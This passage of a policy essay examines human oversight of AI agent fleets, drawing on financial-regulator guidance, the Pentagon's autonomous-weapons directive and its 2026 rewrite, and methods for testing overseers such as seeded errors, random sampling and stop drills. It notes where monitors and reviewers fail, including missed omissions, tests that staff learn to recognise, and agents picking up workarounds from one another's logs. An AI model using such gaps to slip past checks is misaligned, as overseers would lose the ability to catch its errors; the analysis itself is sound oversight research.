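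The FSB's own proposals are mostly about being in command. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four cover governance by the board and senior management, including whether, how and at what scale to adopt an AI technology. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including agents. The final report, published in October, also has 12 practices, according to Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026).

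These practices are not law. GFMA (2026), a lobby group for financial firms, asked the FSB not to let its practices and case studies become prescriptive requirements. According to quintona's *Agent Risk Management*, US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, because they considered the technology too new and fast-changing.

Accountability is a sound principle, but it is not enough without controls. If a bank's AI agents send a customer's savings to a fraudster, accountability determines who has to answer for the loss but does not stop the payment. The prospect of blame may lead executives to install better controls, but only if they expect someone to discover the failure.

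The controls can also cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some asked what would happen if a kill switch shut down a faulty system but also blocked payments across the financial system. Others suggested circuit breakers, which halt activity when it crosses a preset limit. A hazard analysis should therefore cover the stop function as well as the agents.

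According to later minutes from the Bank of England, by June one of the group's workshops was treating the human in the loop as one of several features, alongside adversarial testing and documentation that an auditor can check. That seems better than keeping the human in the loop as the main safeguard or dropping the idea.

### Plans that nobody follows

The most serious objection to management-based regulation is that companies will produce paperwork and change nothing. Coglianese and Crum themselves acknowledge that, without continuing supervision, companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans purely for form's sake.

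This could happen in the accounts office. The finance director might buy a template from a consultant, list only dangers that the company already controls, and sign the same review every six months while the fleet grows from forty agents to sixty. EthicAI's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the FSB's consultation, reports a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in finding such a gap, but Responsible Care suggests that the problem is real.

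Penalties deter fake plans only if they are large enough. Suppose a proper plan costs €50,000 a year more than a fake one, and inspectors visit one company in twenty each year. If they always recognise a fake, the fine has to exceed €1 million to make faking more expensive than complying. If they recognise only half the fakes, it has to exceed €2 million.

A lawmaker can also make the fakes easier to recognise by requiring each company to commit to numbers. The accounts office would declare the most agents it will run per overseer, the most approvals it will leave waiting, and the longest it will take to stop the fleet, and it would be bound by those limits. An inspector who found sixty agents per overseer, when the plan allowed forty, would not need to debate what good management means.

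The company would be tempted to declare generous numbers, so the regulator should ask for the calculation behind each one and be able to reject it. For example, it should reject a claim that one person can review 1,200 actions an hour, because that leaves three seconds for each action.

An inspector could also check the plan's history by picking a recent incident and asking what the company changed because of it. If the fleet has had two new models and several near misses but the hazard analysis hasn't changed, nobody is using it.

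### Inspectors who know less than the company

Regulators may not have the expertise to judge these plans. Even banks struggle to find it. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said a shortage of AI skills might be one reason their own risk departments were slow to approve AI projects. A labour inspectorate or a small national regulator would have even more trouble finding that expertise.

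One of Coglianese and Crum's arguments for management-based regulation is that a regulator writing fixed rules for every kind of agent would have to understand all of them in detail. Under a management-based duty, the company must do most of that work, and the regulator examines the result.

That answers only half of the objection, because noticing what a plan leaves out takes skill. An inspector may read a thorough analysis of forged emails and not realise that agents can also learn workarounds from one another's logs. Outside auditors could provide that skill, but if the company chooses and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, a regulator could assign the auditors and charge the company.

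Regulators have one advantage over any single company: they see everyone's plans. An inspector who has read fifty plans for payment agents will notice when the next one omits a danger that most of the others include. Some participants at the roundtables wanted the Bank to share the good and bad practices its supervisors had observed, which would pass that advantage on to the firms.

### The applicant who wants a person to decide

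The remaining objection is that a management-based duty concerns the fleet's overall performance, so it may not protect the rights of each person affected by a decision. Suppose the supermarket chain's agents reject 1,000 job applicants a week and 2% of the rejections are wrong. The chain might meet every target in its plan while 20 people a week lose a fair chance at a job.

Explaining the system to customers is not enough. The European Banking Authority's Merkeviciute wants human bankers to always be able to tell customers how they are using AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). That explanation would help an applicant understand a rejection, but it wouldn't require anyone to reconsider the decision.

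A system-level duty can exist alongside the individual's claim. In the EU, such a duty could not replace that claim by itself, because the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions would still apply. The Platform Work Directive already combines regular evaluation of the whole system with human review for the individual worker.

Review on request is also feasible. If 5% of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each takes 20 minutes, the reviews will take one person about 17 hours a week. But if the wrongly rejected applicants ask at the same rate as everyone else, only one of the 20 will get a review.

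The plan needs a way to find the other 19. The chain could check a random sample of rejections and treat every successful review as an incident. If a reviewer finds that the agents rejected someone for a CV gap that was parental leave, the chain should search for everyone else they rejected for the same reason and reopen those cases without waiting for the applicants to ask.

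## A system-level rule in use: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has applied a system-level duty to weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. "Engage" here means to use force against a target. For such weapons, the directive relies on design, testing, training and senior approval, and does not require a person to approve each attack.

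The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office receives the requests for senior approval, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group, but experts told Breaking Defense the following month that it added no major new limits.

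### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

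Several more specific duties support this standard. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

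Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and before fielding, or being put into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it at both stages. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

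At the first stage, the officials examine the weapon's design and the plans for testing it. At the second, they need evidence that the controls and training work, and that someone will monitor for changes in how and where the military uses the weapon. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, it goes through both stages again.

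### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
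- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only attacks on equipment, not people. "Supervised" means an operator can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard and go through testing and the department's ordinary approval process.

Suppose a naval base has forty armed drones under one operator to defend it against explosive drone boats. If the drones only point out boats and the operator selects each target, they are semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval. If they select and attack boats by themselves during a mass attack while the operator watches, they are autonomous but still exempt, because they are defending a base. The navy would need that approval to send the same drones along an enemy coast for six hours to find and sink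 boats.

The exemptions therefore depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, so the same drone can move between categories without any change to its hardware. To address this, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption without approval. The department's acquisition rules must also require staff to document why a weapon is exempt.

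In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior officials involved may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. A waiver leaves the human-judgment standard and the testing requirements in force but removes the main check that anyone has met them. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require a review once the emergency is over. A company could easily abuse a clause like that, so a duty for agent fleets should set an expiry date for any waiver and require a review afterward.

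### Where human judgment enters

The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the standard does not mean a weapon operates with a human in the loop. It describes human judgment as broader involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" the military will use the weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

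People therefore exercise most of their judgment before the weapon starts. Engineers decide what it can recognise as a target, senior officials decide whether the military may have it, and a commander decides where to use it and for how long. An operator may be able to stop it once it is running. In the European vocabulary, this is mainly human-in-command oversight, sometimes combined with human-on-the-loop oversight.

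The weakness of judging in advance is that circumstances change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. At 40 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where it was spotted, an area of more than 500 square kilometres that might also contain other vehicles.

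The 2023 text partly covers this case. It allows an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. So the drones could not attack just any tank they found. But the directive doesn't define when a scattered formation stops being a group.

An official who claims that a human is always "in the loop" therefore promises more than the directive requires. For autonomous weapons, the claim contradicts the directive's definition. It is more accurate for semi-autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service equates with a human in the loop. But an operator's single selection can cover a whole formation, and the category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch.

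The claim may still fairly describe what the military does. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the department has not directly ruled it out. Some weapons also have more human involvement than their technology needs. Anduril, a defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. That practice is much easier to abandon than a legal requirement, because commanders could change it without breaching the human-judgment standard.

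### What anyone can verify

An inspector with access to the files could check compliance with much of the directive. The inspector could see whether the three officials had signed, and should find test reports, training certificates, a legal review and a procedure for switching the weapon off. The inspector could also compare the dates of major software changes with the dates of the reviews.

It is much harder to check whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not an appropriate level of judgment. The directive also requires the military to reduce the risk of attacking the wrong target to "acceptable levels". It gives no number for these, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds.

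The directive also does not limit how many weapons one operator may supervise. Anduril describes teams of autonomous systems under a single human operator, and the forty drones at the naval base could become eighty without exceeding any stated ratio. The reviewers could reject a ratio they thought too high, but the word "appropriate" sets no figure in advance, and neither does "effective" in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

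The public record also does not make clear how often the department has used the senior review. The directive does not require it to publish how many weapons it has approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. The absence of reports of offensive autonomous weapons could mean that the review is strict, that there have been few applications, or that approvals are secret. Congress gets more information than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An oversight duty for agent fleets should require regulators to publish at least the number of approvals, refusals and waivers, so that the public can tell if no application is ever refused.

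A review also needs enough qualified people. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

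The survey did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09. The projects included tools for surveillance and tactical decisions as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. But the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding the weapons reviewed under it, so it is a bad sign that some officials building military AI don't know whether it will be monitored.

### Is the key phrase too vague?

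Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise. It objected, among other things, that the central phrase is unclear. If nobody knows what level of judgment is appropriate, a commander could approve a wide area and a long mission, do nothing further, and still argue that they had met the standard. After a wrongful attack, it would be hard to show who had judged badly.

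The US government has defended the vagueness as deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the right level of judgment depends on factors including the weapon's operating environment, its function, the time available and the ways it might fail.

Weapons differ in how much time they leave for human approval, which is a good argument against requiring it for every attack. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, which could hit while the gun waited for approval. A drone that searches a town for enemy vehicles over two hours usually leaves time for a person to look at each one, and a mistake could kill civilians. A single rule for both would be either so strict that the gun was useless or so loose that the drone was dangerous.

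The standard could be defined for each weapon and still be flexible. The directive already sorts weapons into categories to decide which need senior review, so it could also set a minimum level of human judgment for each category. Reviewers could then record what "appropriate" means for each weapon they review, including the longest mission, the largest area and the most weapons per operator. Inspectors could check the weapon's use against these limits.

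Lawfare judged the 2023 version more favourably, as an important step towards balancing speed with safety, because it clarified which weapons need more scrutiny. That judgment is fair on procedure, since the update made it easier to work out who must approve a weapon, but it didn't clarify how much human judgment the approvers should require.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

Human control of weapons became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence but argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power them. President Trump ordered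 federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic went to court.

The directive could not settle that argument, because it permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its review. The two sides disagreed about whether the department, through its own procedures, or the supplier, through its contract, should decide if the technology is reliable enough. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment" and called the department's committee cycles, which last months or years, unacceptable.

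On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The update must be consistent with a policy of speeding up AI adoption and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

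The published memorandum does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to having a human on the loop. A new directive could keep the old standard alongside controllability, but the memorandum does not expressly require it to.

The memorandum also instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Otherwise, a supplier could switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. But the rule means that the government can't count on the supplier to stop a system that goes wrong, so the military's own stop function has to work.

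A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, warning that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident. An ally might then stop US forces from using its bases or airspace. He wanted answers by 26 June to six questions, including whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory and who was working to prevent civilian harm.

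The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public text. The department might have finished a new one without releasing it. It would have to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it could do so without publishing the directive. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy on military AI may remain secret.

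Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Settling the rules first would be safer, because a stricter standard will be more expensive to adopt once the command has trained its people and bought its drones.

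### The Senate's definition

Congress has tried to supply the missing definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence act. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the committee would require of a system:

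- human operators can supervise it
- they have a way to intervene or end its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the people controlling it get adequate monitoring data
- it keeps records of its target selection data and logic
- it operates in line with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

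The proposal would ban outright only nuclear launches and some domestic surveillance, although Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls it a proposed ban. The military could still use lethal autonomous weapons if it incorporated appropriate levels of human judgment, and none of the six elements requires a person to approve each attack. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

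The Senate's list would still improve on the directive, because an inspector can test whether a weapon gives an operator a way to intervene and whether it keeps records. The list's supervision requirement could also be stricter than it looks. The 2023 directive allows weapons that no operator can supervise after launch, as long as they pass the senior review. If the Senate's requirement applies throughout a mission, a drone designed to keep hunting targets after it loses its radio link might not comply.

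A law would also last longer than a directive, because the department can replace the 2023 text it wrote, but only Congress could repeal a statute. But the department would need staff to carry out the law. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, and the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

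The bill has stalled. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debating it, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House had passed its own version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, and by early December no public sign had appeared that it had become law. Negotiators from the two chambers could still change or remove the rules on autonomous weapons.

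### The UN's November decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, but progress has been slow, partly because they disagree over definitions. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules. The UN's New Agenda for Peace had aimed for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Just Security, but the United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty.

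Like the Pentagon, the negotiators will have to choose how specific to make their wording. A phrase as open as "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be easier for many countries to sign, but each could then decide for itself what the phrase required.

### What carries over to software agents

The directive does not apply to software agents in general. It covers only weapons, and it excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities". That exclusion includes AI agents that break into enemy computer networks, which are probably the military systems most similar to commercial software agents. So the Pentagon's experience can suggest how to write a duty for agent fleets, but it is not evidence that such a duty works for software.

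Software that recommends targets is a harder case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, even if a separate drone or missile carries out the strike. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in *SCHUFA*. In both cases, a rule that covers only the last step misses the system that made most of the decision. An oversight duty for fleets of AI agents should therefore cover the orchestrator as well as the agent that takes the final action, such as making a payment.

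Several of the directive's requirements would work in the accounts office with little change.

| In the directive | In the accounts office | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Three officials approve the weapon before development and again before use | The finance director, the head of IT and an internal auditor approve the design, then the tested fleet | Their signatures and the test results they saw |
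| The weapon keeps to the intended time and area | Agents keep to set suppliers, amounts and hours | Whether the software blocks a test payment outside the limits |
| It breaks off or asks for input if it can't | Agents set aside any invoice they can't process within the limits | What happens to an invoice that nobody could process correctly |
| A substantial change requires a new review | A new model, tool or task requires a new review | Dates of changes and of reviews |
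| Staff document why a weapon is exempt | The company documents why a small fleet needs no senior approval | Whether the reason matches how staff use the fleet |

The two-stage approval is probably the most useful of these. Reviewers can reject a design that gives one manager too many agents before much work has gone into building it. They can then check test results to see whether the manager can oversee her agents before the system is put to use.

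Other parts transfer less well. A weapon's mission usually ends within hours, so the commander's judgment about conditions has to stay valid only briefly. The invoice fleet runs every working day, so its mandate needs an expiry date.

Software also changes more often than most weapons. If the vendor updates its model every month and three senior people must approve each update twice, they would make 72 decisions a year for one fleet. The company would have to reserve the full review for substantial updates.

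The directive has to focus mainly on what happens before a weapon is used, because nobody can reverse a lethal attack. An accounts office can correct more of its mistakes than an army can, for example by paying a supplier it missed or recovering a duplicate payment, so reviewing actions afterwards protects people better there.

Finally, the directive includes no way for the people a weapon might harm to challenge a decision. That may be unavoidable in war, but it would be a serious defect in a rule for the supermarket chain's hiring agents, because a person can still reverse a rejection.

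## Testing whether oversight works

Someone has to test the accounts manager and the system around her to find out whether she would notice a fraudulent payment. An inspector can't learn this by confirming that the right people signed a plan for forty agents.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes one possible test, in which overseers work for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override the right ones. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and running tests if the checklist results are unclear. Those results will usually be unclear when each person oversees forty agents, so an assessor should plan to do both.

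### Four conditions and their evidence

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. The table lists a question for each condition and the evidence an assessor could collect to answer it.

| Condition | Question | Evidence in the accounts office |
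|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she can change the outcome | If she stops something, does it stay stopped? | A rejected test payment, a stop drill, and what happened after her last 20 rejections |
| Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation and what to do | Can she see what makes a request dangerous? | Her approval screen compared with the company's records, and her results on seeded errors |
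| Self-control: she can make a decision and follow through | Could anyone stay attentive for a whole shift? | Rotas, approvals per hour, and catch rates early and late in the day |
| Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk | Does anything reward her for approving? | Bonus rules, targets, and how the company treated the last person who halted the fleet |

Overseers can appear to have causal power when they don't. Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) adds the question of whether overseers of hiring systems can change outputs outside the exceptional cases that the designers defined in advance.

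An overseer's self-control depends heavily on the job. If overseeing a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues consider the oversight ineffective, however good the controls are. EU airport rules allow for limited attention by requiring that people screening cabin bags normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then take at least ten minutes off, as quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre. An assessor can check a rota against a rule like that in an afternoon.

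Intentions are the hardest condition to observe, so the assessor should look at incentives and instructions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a firm that assesses insurance claims and tells its staff not to decide in the customer's favour too often. Sterz and colleagues warn that if every override requires a written report, overseers may let a bad output through to avoid explaining themselves.

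Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each of their four conditions is enough. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which an assessor can at least partly measure. If oversight is tested this way, the four conditions are most useful for working out why a test went badly.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real cases to see whether the overseer catches it. Suppose the assessor writes 50 fake requests to change a supplier's bank details, each with a flaw the manager could find, such as an unfamiliar sender. The software mixes them into her normal work. If she approves one, the software blocks the change, so no money moves.

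If she handles eight approvals an hour and one in 32 is a seed, she sees two seeds a day and the test takes five weeks. At five minutes per seed, she spends about four hours on them in total.

She catches 35 of the 50, a catch rate of 70%. A different 50 might have given a different result, so the assessor needs a range. The simplest formula for a 95% interval, where p is the catch rate and n the number of seeds, is:

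p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives 57% to 83%. But it breaks down at the extremes: if she had caught all 50, it would give a range of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval is more accurate for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

It gives 56% to 81% for 35 out of 50, and 93% to 100% for a perfect score.

The range matters for the finance director's decisions. Suppose fraudsters try ten times a year to divert €18,000 each time. At a 70% catch rate, three attempts succeed and the company loses €54,000. Across the whole interval, the expected loss runs from about €34,000 to €79,000. If the director requires an 80% catch rate, the manager probably falls short, but the test doesn't quite rule out that she meets it. Narrowing the range to about five points either way would take roughly 320 seeds, or 32 weeks at two per working day.

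The assessor should also count the genuine requests the manager rejects, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every seeded one. The director should set the pass mark before the test, so that the company can't decide after seeing the result that 70% is enough.

### Random sampling

Seeds test the manager, but most of the fleet's actions never reach her. Someone can test those by taking a random sample of all the fleet's actions and checking each one thoroughly.

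If 0.5% of actions are faulty, each has a 99.5% chance of being fine. The chance that n randomly chosen actions are all fine is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, that number has to fall to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) = 597.6

So the checker has to review 598 actions. Dividing three by the fault rate gives almost the same answer, 600, and is easier to remember.

The formula assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If the checker catches only 70% of them, the detectable fault rate is 0.35%, and the sample has to grow to 855. The checker also needs the agent's log, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors.

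Sampling measures the system but does little to stop any given harm. The fleet takes 9,600 consequential actions in an eight-hour day, so a sample of 598 covers about 6% of them. A fraudulent payment therefore has about a 6% chance of being sampled, and the money may be gone by the time anyone checks. On a day with 48 faults, the sample would contain about three, and the other 45 would take effect unless something else caught them.

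Even a sample with no faults would be consistent with nearly 48 faults a day. To catch rare but serious mistakes, the company should sample the riskiest kinds of action more heavily or keep requiring approval for them.

The company should record when each fault was found, as well as the number of faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this by sampling AI-generated work at random and noting whether people found each defect during review, after review, or once the work was in use. In the accounts office, if a supplier reports a fault after the manager approved the payment, the fault is evidence about her review as well as about the agent.

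### Override rates, review times and stop drills

Companies can get some measures from their logs without planting anything. The most obvious is the override rate, the share of requests that the overseer rejects or changes. For example, two managers who each receive 1,000 requests, reject ten and approve the rest unchanged both have an override rate of 1%.

| | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
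| Faulty requests | 10 | 50 |
| Faulty requests rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Good requests rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Faulty requests approved | 1 | 40 |

Two fleets with low override rates can have logs that look the same, even if one has good agents and careful reviews and the other has neither. A high override rate is ambiguous too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight, and Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override a system to feel "needed".

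Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend auditing cases where the overseer agreed with the system, and requiring the overseer to write down a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Writing down reasons would be a nuisance for routine approvals but reasonable for a change of bank details.

Review times are more useful for identifying inadequate reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can check a supplier's bank details in three seconds, but if a request stayed open for five minutes, the manager may have phoned the supplier or gone to get coffee. If the company sets a minimum time, staff can simply wait before clicking.

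A stop drill tests causal power directly. The assessor might have a test agent schedule the same dummy payment repeatedly, starting at 3:20 p.m., then record when the manager notices, when she decides to act, when the last agent stops, and whether the four o'clock payment run is on hold.

If a drill begins with an email telling the overseer to press the button, she doesn't have to work out what has gone wrong, which is probably what caused most of OpenAI's delay in September. Results will also look better in an announced drill on a quiet morning than in a real emergency. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and a successful drill announced in advance is only slightly stronger evidence.

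### Airports

Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. In the version the US Federal Aviation Administration used in 2000, a miss stopped the conveyor belt and the screener had to search the bag, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The agency collected the results every three months. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

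The best evidence on whether such tests work comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

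Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught planted images more often than real items, which they found 79% of the time. The catch rate on planted items is therefore better for comparing people, or tracking the same people over time, than for predicting how many real threats they will catch.

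The study also shows how many seeds a fair comparison needs. With about 100 per screener, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took 214 seeds on average. The number needed would differ in an accounts office, but 50 seeds are probably too few to justify disciplining the manager.

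### Trials with AI agents

The dangerous commands that Anthropic planted among its testers' approval requests were seeded errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that gives more detail about how people miss them. In the trial, 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

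Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they got wrong, so asking them how they had done would have been little help. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests choosing overseers who know the work itself.

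Time spent on a task was the clearest sign of whether people resolved the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they did and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking.

The effect of a warning seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they are a reason to space seeded defects unpredictably, since a manager who has just caught one may be unusually alert for the next.

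An AI monitor needs testing in the same way. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, which is a good reason to use more than one. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The accounts office should include omissions among its seeds, because a dangerous request may look fine if an earlier agent left out the sender's unfamiliar address. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged everything might have scored well.

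### Staff who learn to spot the test

Seeds stop working if people recognise them. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. Scores at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more when the average catch rate approaches 90%, starting with the easiest images.

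The opposite problem is that seeds may not resemble the mistakes agents make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors may look unlike human ones, which makes them harder for reviewers to identify. An assessor who invents 50 clumsy forgeries could measure only how well the manager spots clumsy ones. Building seeds from the fleet's own mistakes and near misses would help, though it can't cover mistakes nobody has noticed yet.

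Planting errors to test reviewers also changes how well they perform, because people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and planted errors make errors less rare. This helps while the testing continues, but a company that stops after five weeks shouldn't expect the same catch rate afterwards. Baggage screeners may also relax about a bag once the system tells them it contains no planted image. Occasional covert tests, with no message afterwards, reduce both problems.

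### Surveillance and cost

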